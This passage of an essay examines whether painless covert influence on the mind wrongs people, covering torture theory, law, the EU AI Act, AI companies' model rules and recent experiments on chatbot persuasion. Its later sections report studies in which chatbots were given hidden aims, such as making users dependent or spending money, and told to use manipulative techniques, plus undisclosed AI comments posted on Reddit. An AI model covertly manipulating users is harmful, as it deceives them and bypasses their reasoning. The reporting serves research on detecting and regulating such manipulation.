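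Sussman argues that torture makes victims feel complicit in what is done to them, which Daniel's drug doesn't do to Ruth. Her own trust leads her to sign away the house, but she isn't at odds with herself while she does it. So Sussman's account gives us a reason to think that torture is worse than the sum of its parts, but it doesn't show how bad it is to turn someone's agency against her without her feeling it.

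### Victims who didn't break

The Encyclopedia objects that Sussman treats the complete takeover of a person's will as essential to torture, even though some victims resist. Australian police handcuffed a criminal named James Finch to a chair and beat him severely, but he wouldn't talk. Steve Biko, the South African activist, seems to have been prepared to die rather than let his torturers break him. Both men were tortured, though neither came to share his torturer's point of view.

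Sussman could reply that even a man who resists has to fight his own body, which is already a kind of self-division. That seems true, but pain still explains much of what is wrong with torture. The Encyclopedia holds that torture involves two evils, extreme suffering and a substantial loss of autonomy, and that either would be enough to condemn it. Its current entry on torture reports that all the detailed accounts of what is wrong with torture focus on extreme suffering, and that some, including Sussman's, put greater emphasis on autonomy.

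McMahan, who also opposes torture, thinks that unexplained appeals to the victim's dignity do not help the case against it (*Torture in Principle and in Practice*, 2008). This complaint applies less to Sussman than to most, because he describes something specific that happens to the victim.

Sussman also claims that we hold a stronger presumption against torture than against killing. If he is right, Thomson's principle has a problem, because someone who survives brief torture may live a long and happy life and so lose much less than someone who dies. The Encyclopedia makes this point about survival but uses it to argue that torture isn't always worse than killing. Anyone who agrees with Sussman would have to say that stringency depends partly on how a person is treated, as it seemed to when the judge pinched Alfred's nose.

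### The case for putting pain first

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Some modern philosophers defend "suffering-focused" ethics, which puts reducing suffering ahead of other aims. Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), argued that we have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to promote happiness. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) gives special priority to preventing the most extreme suffering. One can hold such a view and still care about deliberation, but its strictest defenders can argue that pain is bad in itself, while bypassing someone's deliberation is bad only for its consequences.

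People who think pain weighs more than painless control can begin with how we explain why each is bad. Describing how a toothache feels is enough to explain why it is bad, but to explain why covert influence is bad, we usually mention something further, such as a lost house, a broken friendship or the danger of worse to come. When we remove these further harms, as in the example of the barista's coffee, people's objections become weaker and less certain.

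They can also compare human influences with natural ones. A toothache caused by decay is as bad for Ruth as one caused by a malicious stranger's device. But suppose an hour of sunshine makes her trust Daniel as much as the drug did, regardless of whether he is honest. Nobody would say she has suffered a misfortune. If bypassed deliberation were bad for her in itself, the sunshine should be bad for her too.

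Finally, many beings can suffer but can't deliberate, including mice, newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Theories that base rights on the capacities of adults have trouble with them, as Ripstein's sovereignty principle did with babies. Thomson traces our rights to both our ability to act on moral requirements and our having interests of our own. A cat has interests but can't do something because it ought to, so her view seems to imply that hurting a cat doesn't infringe its rights. Hurting the cat may still be wrong, but if so, the pain is surely the main reason. A defender of the strict view would say that pain is also the main reason not to hurt an adult, and that theories about autonomy obscure this.

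The strict view implies that ten minutes of toothache is worse than fifty years of secret control over everything Ruth does, provided that she and everyone else are as content as they would be without it. People who hold this view can still disapprove of Daniel, because most people who secretly drug others eventually cause a lot of suffering.

### The reply from autonomy

A defender of autonomy can accept that pain is bad in itself and that it matters most in a mouse's life. It doesn't follow that pain is the only thing that matters in Ruth's life. Adults can have a complaint about painless control that mice can't, just as they can about slander.

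The sunshine example is a good argument against counting every bypassed decision as a harm. It is weaker against the claim that Daniel wrongs Ruth, because only a person can violate her rights. So the defender of autonomy should probably concede that the neutral drug reduces Ruth's well-being little, if at all, and argue that her right against it is more stringent than that loss would suggest. The defender then has to reject the Aggravation Principle, or at least add to it.

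Her best positive argument is that people decide for themselves how much pain matters. Some women choose to give birth without pain relief, runners finish races on blistered feet, and prisoners go on hunger strike, while other people ask for as much anaesthetic as they can get. If avoiding pain always mattered most, the runners and the hunger strikers would be making a mistake that others might correct by secretly drugging them. A doctor who slips a hunger striker a sedative that makes him want his dinner reduces his suffering, but also takes away his decision about what was worth suffering for.

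A hedonist can answer that a hunger striker cares about relieving other people's suffering, and that a runner expects to enjoy having finished. This explains some of the cases, but not why so many people would accept ten minutes of toothache to stop someone secretly arranging their marriage, even if they were sure of being equally happy either way. A hedonist has to call that choice irrational. He might reply that people can't really believe the assurance about happiness, which is fair, since we rarely have good grounds for such an assurance in real life.

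The same test counts against the defender of autonomy when little is at stake. Most people would surely rather have someone secretly steer their choice of one lunch than have the toothache. If the defender gives weight to control because people have authority over their own lives, she should accept their judgment here too. Autonomy then gives us a reason to let each person decide how to weigh pain against control, but it doesn't imply that control is always worse.

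### How people judge harmless wrongs

Much of this argument relies on intuitions about acts that cause no felt damage. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody. In one story, a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it. Many people condemned these acts, although American college students were more permissive. People's answers about whether seeing the act would bother them predicted their moral judgments better than their answers about whether it was harmful.

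In five studies reported in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people tended to perceive victims and suffering automatically, even in supposedly harmless wrongs. Schein and Gray argued in 2018 that people condemn an act to the extent that it seems harmful to them, regardless of how much harm a philosopher would find in it. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues re-examined Haidt's story about a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use contraception and have no regrets. They found that many people who condemned the pair didn't believe the act was as harmless as described.

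These findings are awkward for anyone whose argument relies on the example of the neutral drug. A reader may agree that the drug does Ruth no damage but still imagine that it does, whereas nobody has to imagine anything extra to see why a toothache is bad. But people who see harm in the drug aren't necessarily mistaken. They may think, as some theories of well-being imply, that being steered is itself bad for Ruth.

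Research suggests that many people are fairly tolerant of hidden influence. In a survey of several hundred Americans for *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), Cass Sunstein found that about four in ten approved of subliminal advertisements in cinemas to discourage smoking and overeating. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers found that most people think someone who agrees to something because of a lie has still consented, even if the truth would have changed her mind. They were much less willing to say this about someone who agreed because of a threat.

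Neither result shows that people think hidden influence is harmless or permissible. Someone can approve of the cinema advertisements because she thinks preventing lung cancer justifies them, and Sommers's participants could still think the liar did wrong. A more direct test would be to ask people to choose between the toothache and each kind of steering in the table, and then ask what damage they had imagined.

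## How do laws and AI companies' rules treat painless influence on the mind?

In "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel found it strange that cutting someone's hair, gripping them firmly or causing them a few seconds of minor pain can be a crime, while deliberately making them suffer mentally often isn't. The difference is even greater when the victim doesn't suffer. In one of their examples, which Douglas and Forsberg report, a restaurant spikes its customers' drinks with a substance that makes them hungrier. The customers eat a large dinner, pay for it and go home happy.

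A prosecutor in England might struggle to show that painless influence on the mind caused bodily harm. In *R v Chan-Fook* (1994), the Court of Appeal held that "actual bodily harm" can include psychiatric injury, but not mere emotions such as fear, distress or panic. The House of Lords confirmed in 1997 that the victim must have a recognisable psychiatric illness. Influence that only gives someone a large appetite, or makes them wrongly trust their brother for an hour, doesn't meet that test.

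The law on poisoning comes closer to Daniel's drug. An 1861 statute made it a crime to give someone a "noxious thing" with intent to injure, aggrieve or annoy them. But in *R v Weatherall* (1968), a man put a sleeping tablet in his wife's tea so that he could search her handbag for proof of an affair, and the court found too little evidence that he intended to injure, aggrieve or annoy her. In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to control or coerce a partner or relative, but only if the victim fears violence or suffers serious alarm or distress, so the offence doesn't cover control that the victim never notices.

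Bublitz and Merkel proposed a human right to mental self-determination and a new crime of severe interference with another person's mind. Ligthart explains that the right would protect people from severe interventions that undermine their mental control or exploit existing weaknesses. Bublitz and Merkel argued that a state obviously may not use painless brain technology to change its citizens' desires, so citizens must have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think this is too quick, since we might forbid the state to do this simply because it would usually do more harm than good. That is a fair objection, but if this were the only reason for the ban, a citizen whom the state had secretly improved would have no complaint of her own.

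Italy once had a similar crime, *plagio*, which meant bringing another person into a state of total subjection. In 1968 a court in Rome sentenced the writer Aldo Braibanti to nine years in prison for doing this to two young men, in a trial that dwelt on his homosexuality. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 1981 because it was too vague for anyone to tell subjection from ordinary influence. Bublitz and Merkel's narrower proposal might avoid this problem for drugs and electrodes, where a prosecutor can prove what the defendant did, but the problem would be harder to avoid for conversation.

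### Signatures and confessions

Courts object much more readily to painless influence when they only have to decide whether the victim's act should have legal effect. In *Townsend v. Sain* (1963), Chicago police had arrested Charles Townsend, a nineteen-year-old heroin addict. When he showed signs of withdrawal, a police doctor injected him with phenobarbital and hyoscine. He felt better and soon confessed to a murder. Hyoscine, also called scopolamine, has a reputation as a "truth serum", and the US Supreme Court found it hard to imagine a less voluntary confession than one produced by a drug with the effect of a truth serum. It held that such a confession would be inadmissible even if the doctor and the police didn't know what the drug could do, and ordered a hearing to establish the facts.

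The injection relieved Townsend's suffering, so pain can't explain the Court's objection to it. The Court later narrowed the principle in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), where a man with psychosis had confessed because he believed God had told him to. The Court allowed the confession because the police hadn't coerced him, and it explained *Townsend* as a case of police wrongdoing. So a confession from someone whose mind isn't working freely is excluded only if an official contributed to that condition.

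Contract law gives Ruth similar protection. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993), a husband pressed his wife into remortgaging their home so that he could buy shares. The House of Lords held that someone who proves actual undue influence doesn't also have to prove that the deal was bad for her. Lord Browne-Wilkinson compared it to fraud, and pointed out that a fraudster can't defend himself by arguing that his victim benefited. Mrs Pitt still lost, because the lender hadn't known what her husband did. A drug is an unusual form of undue influence, but the same reasoning would let Ruth cancel the sale to Daniel even if it had saved her from ruin.

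This difference between criminal and contract law is defensible. If a court cancels the sale, Daniel loses only a bargain he had no right to, whereas a prison sentence needs a stronger justification. But cancelling the sale helps Ruth only if she discovers what happened, and it doesn't help someone whose vote or mood a stranger has altered.

### Torture with and without pain

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for purposes such as obtaining a confession, with the involvement of a public official. If secret police gave a dissident a drug that painlessly erased her political convictions, and she left prison content, the act wouldn't fit this definition, however monstrous it was, because it caused her no severe pain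 or suffering.

It would fit Article 2 of the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture (1985). The first part of the article's definition also concerns pain or suffering, but neither has to be severe. The second part adds methods intended "to obliterate the personality of the victim or to diminish his physical or mental ...", even if they cause no pain or anguish. Read literally, the words about capacities might cover an hour of impaired judgment. Daniel still would not be a torturer, because the Convention applies only to public officials and people who act at their instigation.

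The US torture statute, which covers acts abroad, mentions drugs but still requires suffering. It defines severe mental pain or suffering as prolonged mental harm from one of several causes, including the use or threatened use of "mind-altering substances" or other procedures calculated to profoundly disrupt the senses or the personality. So for a prosecutor, proving that someone was drugged isn't enough. The dissident's jailers could argue that she has suffered no prolonged mental harm, since she is calmer than she was before.

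The Inter-American definition seems better for this case, because it would be perverse if the jailers could escape a torture charge by making their method more thorough. One can still defend the UN definition, since many people think torture is uniquely terrible because of what its victims go through, and a state can outlaw the painless erasure of convictions as a separate crime.

### Freedom of thought and mental integrity

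Human rights law protects the mind mainly through the rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity". The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't use the phrase, but the European Court of Human Rights has found the same protection in Article 8, on private life. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that none of these texts explains what mental integrity is.

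The Court can find an interference with the body even when there is no injury. Ligthart reports that swabbing the inside of someone's cheek against their will infringes the right to bodily integrity, though it takes seconds and usually causes no suffering. For the mind, the Court has held that bullying, well-founded fear of violence and damage to reputation can count, even if the victim doesn't become ill. But the effects must be "sufficiently adverse", and the Court hasn't settled whether secretly making someone happier or more attentive would qualify. If the Court treats the mind as it treats the body, a painless neurointervention probably infringes the right. A government could still try to justify the infringement, for example as a proportionate way of preventing crime.

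Freedom of thought is absolute, so no interference with it can be justified. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argues that this freedom includes a right not to have one's thoughts or opinions manipulated. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its expert on freedom of religion or belief, described growing scholarly support for this view. Others say freedom of thought protects only against indoctrination and brainwashing by the state. This narrower reading is more practical, because if an absolute right covered all manipulation, a health ministry that exaggerated slightly in an anti-smoking campaign would violate it, however many lives the campaign saved.

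Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, considers a case where the choice between these rights could matter. Researchers are studying whether magnetic brain stimulation can increase empathy, and a state might one day impose it on violent offenders. Although it may cause hardly any suffering or physical side effects, Shaw argues that it would still threaten the offenders' mental integrity, because the wrong lies in disrespect for their rational agency. But she also doubts that prison is much better when it damages prisoners' minds to a similar degree, even unintentionally.

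American courts agree that people have a fundamental right against government manipulation of their thoughts, but they disagree about how much it covers. *Neurofeedback* reports that some courts describe it as freedom from "unwanted interference" with the mind and others as freedom from mind "control". If a government agent had put the drug in Ruth's tea, that would clearly be unwanted interference, but it might not be control, since she still makes up her own mind about the contract.

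In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, urging governments to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought from technology that measures or alters nervous system activity. The recommendation isn't binding and mainly concerns devices and the data they collect. A headset that read a shopper's brain activity and adjusted its advertisements would be a central case, but a chatbot that achieved the same result through conversation alone would not. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Istace advises finding out how far existing rights already protect the mind before creating new ones. That is sensible, but this can be hard to assess because judges have so rarely applied those rights to influence that nobody feels.

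### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein argues for adding a right not to be manipulated, whether or not brain technology is involved. He describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would affect their emotions. Users who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer themselves. The experiment alarmed many people, even though it had presumably made some users slightly more cheerful.

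Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but he is more cautious about turning it into law. Lying isn't illegal in general, and a general ban on manipulation would be vaguer than a ban on lying. He would therefore start with specific practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as a hotel advertising rooms for "just $200 a night" and then adding $90 in compulsory fees. A US federal rule that took effect in May 2025 requires hotels to advertise the full price.

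The comparison with theft works well for hidden fees. It also shows why benefiting the victim is no excuse, since a thief who takes your old coat and leaves a better one has still stolen. But it is less helpful with Facebook's cheerful users, or with the barista's customer, who lost neither money nor time. Sunstein's moral right would cover them if Facebook and the barista failed to respect their capacity for reflective choice, but his first legal steps probably wouldn't.

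American consumer law requires actual or likely injury for some violations but not for others. The Federal Trade Commission can call a business practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. To call a practice deceptive, the Commission needs to show only that it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. So a covert influence that involves no misleading claim, such as a word flashed too briefly to notice, has to meet the stricter test for unfairness.

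### The European Union's ban, condition by condition

The best-known law on manipulation by AI is the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists four conditions for the ban to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission also treats a causal link as a separate requirement, which makes five. The guidelines aren't binding, and they were still awaiting formal approval in January 2026, according to *Boundaries Of AI*, a summary by the law firm Simont Braun.

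Suppose that an estate agency runs a chatbot that helps people sell their homes, and that it flashes the word "sign" on Ruth's screen.

The ban's first condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, which the agency does. Daniel's drug isn't an AI system. Even if he used a chatbot on his sister, the ban probably wouldn't apply to him, because the Act's duties on users don't cover personal, non-professional activity.

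Second, the system must use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The flashed word closely matches the Commission's example of a subliminal technique, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes. The ban extends beyond hidden influence. *Recital 29*, the part of the preamble that explains it, also mentions techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that have learned to manipulate from their training, even if no human planned the tactics.

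The third condition is that the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A system that only changed people's moods, as the barista did, would fall outside the ban unless the change led them to decide something.

Fourth, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 mentioned only physical or psychological harm, which might not have covered a woman who calmly signed away her house. By the spring of 2023, the draft in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) required "significant harm" instead. According to the recital, this includes sufficiently important effects on financial interests as well as on physical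 or psychological health. The Commission would consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, still calls the concept of significant harm ambiguous.

Finally, the technique must plausibly lead to the distorted decision and the harm. If the agency's chatbot flashed its message but Ruth sold at a loss only because her divorce lawyer had told her to, the agency would have a defence.

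### Does a harmless manipulation fall outside the ban?

The table applies the main conditions to three versions of the chatbot's influence, assuming that the flashed word works.

| Condition | Ruth loses a home she would have kept | She would have sold anyway | The sale saves her from ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Met | Met | Met |
| Subliminal technique | Met | Met | Met |
| A decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken | Met | Not met | Met |
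| Significant harm | Probably met | Not met | Not met |

So Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover harmless or beneficial manipulation, and the Commission accepts this. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the Commission doesn't think the chatbot is likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh these effects. This reasoning resembles the counterfactual account of harm, but a smoker who would have refused subliminal treatment might still object.

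A lawyer could argue that the ban covers otherwise harmless cases because losing control of a decision is itself a significant harm. The wording of the recital leaves room for this, since it introduces its list of harms with "in particular", so the list isn't complete. But every influence that meets the third condition impairs someone's ability to decide. If that were enough for significant harm, the fourth condition would be redundant, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless.

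Requiring harm is a reasonable way to keep such heavy fines away from ordinary advertising, but other European rules don't require it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) uses nearly the same language about impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and a practice can be illegal under it without causing any further harm. The EU's rules on broadcasting and video services ban subliminal techniques in advertising. An advertiser may not flash a hidden message during a video even if it only persuades viewers to buy a soap they like. Harmless influence with no commercial purpose, such as a chatbot covertly shifting its users' opinions, remains largely outside all of these rules.

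The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left point (a) unchanged. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban on intimate images depends on consent, and nobody has to prove that the person pictured suffered or even knew about the image. Legislators could have written the ban on subliminal techniques in the same way. This would be harder for manipulation in general, because people can say whether they agreed to a picture much more easily than whether they agreed to an emphasis or a tone of voice.

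### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies also set rules for their own models. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may offer evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also gives a rough test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

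Claude's rule doesn't depend on harm. Claude would break it by exploiting a bias to frighten a smoker into quitting, even if he lived ten years longer as a result. This makes the rule stricter than the EU's ban and close to Ratoff's test. Almost no conversation bypasses reasoning completely, so how the rule applies depends largely on which means count as "illegitimate".

Harm does matter elsewhere in the constitution. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict and adjust what it does, but Anthropic doesn't let them use it to manipulate their customers against those customers' interests, for example through false urgency or threats. The honesty rules govern only Claude's own conduct, so if Daniel asked Claude to help him write a message that would make Ruth feel guilty about keeping the house, Claude would have to weigh the likely harms and benefits of helping.

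The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from ever steering a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Breaking this rule doesn't require harm either, but the rule concerns the model's aim more than its method. Irving had no agenda of his own when he tricked Tonya into keeping her resolution, so a model that did the same might not break it. The model would probably still violate the document's other provisions on honesty and respect for users' autonomy.

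OpenAI prohibits others from using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It allows a model to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views. The limit depends on targeting and scale, and applying it doesn't require showing that a voter was worse off for changing her mind.

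The companies' rules cover many harmless cases that the EU's ban misses, but they protect users much less than a law would. A company can change its rules at any time, and a manipulated user can't sue under them. But if a company advertised that its models never manipulate anyone and knew that they did, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive without having to show that the manipulation harmed anyone.

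## How strongly does covert influence by AI act on people?

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely changed people's political views in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

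The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 moves someone in the middle past about 1 person in 100, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past about 14. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

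The experiment estimates how much a covert chatbot would influence people in ordinary use, which is arguably more useful to know than the effect of hiding an argument's purpose. It doesn't show that hiding the purpose removes most of an argument's persuasive effect. The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when the topic came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so its users may have read far fewer arguments than people in the open conversation. To isolate the effect of hiding the purpose, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments and tell only one group what the arguments were for.

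Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for any single user. But if a chatbot with 100 million users shifted opinion among them by 1 percentage point in one direction, a million people would hold a different view because of it.

### One open conversation

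The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from conversations in which it simply argues its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, because people's ratings can drift even when nobody tries to persuade them.

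The effect is the difference between the persuaded group's average final rating and the control group's. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100. So these points aren't the same as the 21 percentage points on Velez and colleagues' yes-or-no question.

| Persuader | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
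| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it.

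The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

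Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same research group, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

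Special training and instructions to supply plenty of information increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model told to produce as many facts as it can may run out of accurate information and start making things up, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

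Participants in the later experiments were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The effects aren't limited to British policy questions. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments before recent elections in which chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The researchers had told all participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and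 Le tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Using manipulative techniques and changing minds

Most of these chatbots argued for a position, and the researchers didn't ask them to manipulate anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did ask a chatbot to manipulate people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards one of two investment funds or food supplements. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards instead.

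The researchers measured how often the model used eight techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, separately from whether people changed their minds. They counted the techniques only in the conversations about public policy, where 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it hadn't.

Using manipulative techniques more than three times as often did not make the model significantly better at changing people's beliefs about policy or persuading them to agree to sign a petition. Both versions of the model did better than the cards on both measures. The results in the other areas were less consistent. On investment, the instruction to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of more people who already leaned towards the position the model argued for, but it didn't win over more opponents or persuade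 more people to invest their bonus. On supplements, it did win over more opponents.

The cards were slanted too, so these comparisons show only what the model added to one-sided reading. They are also weak evidence about other countries, since results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States.

Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation always causes "process harm", even when it fails. The counterfactual account of harm can't easily support this, because someone who ignores an appeal to guilt may be no worse off. Their claim is easier to defend if it means that even a failed attempt wrongs the person.

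*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) also found that manipulative language and changes of mind don't always go together. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim that served its supposed owner, such as making the user dependent on it or getting her to spend money. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

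Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. Some people moved away from the chatbot's aim, and others may just have given a slightly different number the second time. We therefore can't use the average to judge how strongly the hidden aims affected people.

Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Whether a method detected manipulative tactics was almost unrelated to how far the person's belief moved. Only a general persuasiveness score correlated with the change in belief, and only weakly (0.137). So a rule against manipulative techniques and a ban that depends on their effects would often apply to different conversations.

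### Does it help to know?

If an influence gets much of its power from being hidden, revealing it should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim. Some used an ordinary chat window, while others used one in which a program called DISARM labelled manipulative replies during the conversation, highlighted the relevant words and explained what aim they might serve. People who saw these warnings moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those who didn't.

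That is a large reduction, but DISARM gave people a strong argument against following the advice as well as revealing the hidden influence. People read that a particular sentence was manipulating them and why that might be harmful. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests simpler notices. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Another label made little difference. The statistical method pulled each issue's estimate towards the average, which makes the agreement across issues less striking. The researchers had also chosen issues on which earlier chatbots were especially persuasive. Still, this experiment gives better evidence than the DISARM result does that knowing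 a chatbot's purpose matters, because the notice didn't also criticise what the chatbot said.

Warnings didn't clearly help shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a product with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored products, and most didn't notice the promotion. When the researchers told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, more than half still chose one of them. The share was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

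The researchers also told one version of the chatbot to conceal that it was trying to persuade. That version did noticeably worse, with only 40.7 percent of participants choosing a sponsored product. Concealment seems to weaken persuasion, since a chatbot that must not appear to be selling can't praise a product very warmly. Getting people to pick a product is also easier than getting them to give up money for it. When participants could keep the product or take cash, the type of chatbot made no reliable difference to how many kept it.

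Biased writing suggestions are harder to notice because the person seems to be writing the text herself. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions afterwards were closer to it, though many hadn't noticed the slant. In later experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reliably prevent the shift in opinion.

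These results may be mixed because a warning helps only if people can use it to discount something specific. Someone who knows that a chatbot is promoting a policy can be more sceptical of its arguments, but if she knows only that her writing assistant is biased, she may not be able to tell which of her own sentences to distrust. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which used chatbots slanted for or against higher defence spending, similarly describes evidence that recognising bias doesn't protect people, although knowing more about AI helps a little.

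### The bots on Reddit

The people in these experiments had at least agreed to take part in research, unlike the users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For about four months, ending in March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts there to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

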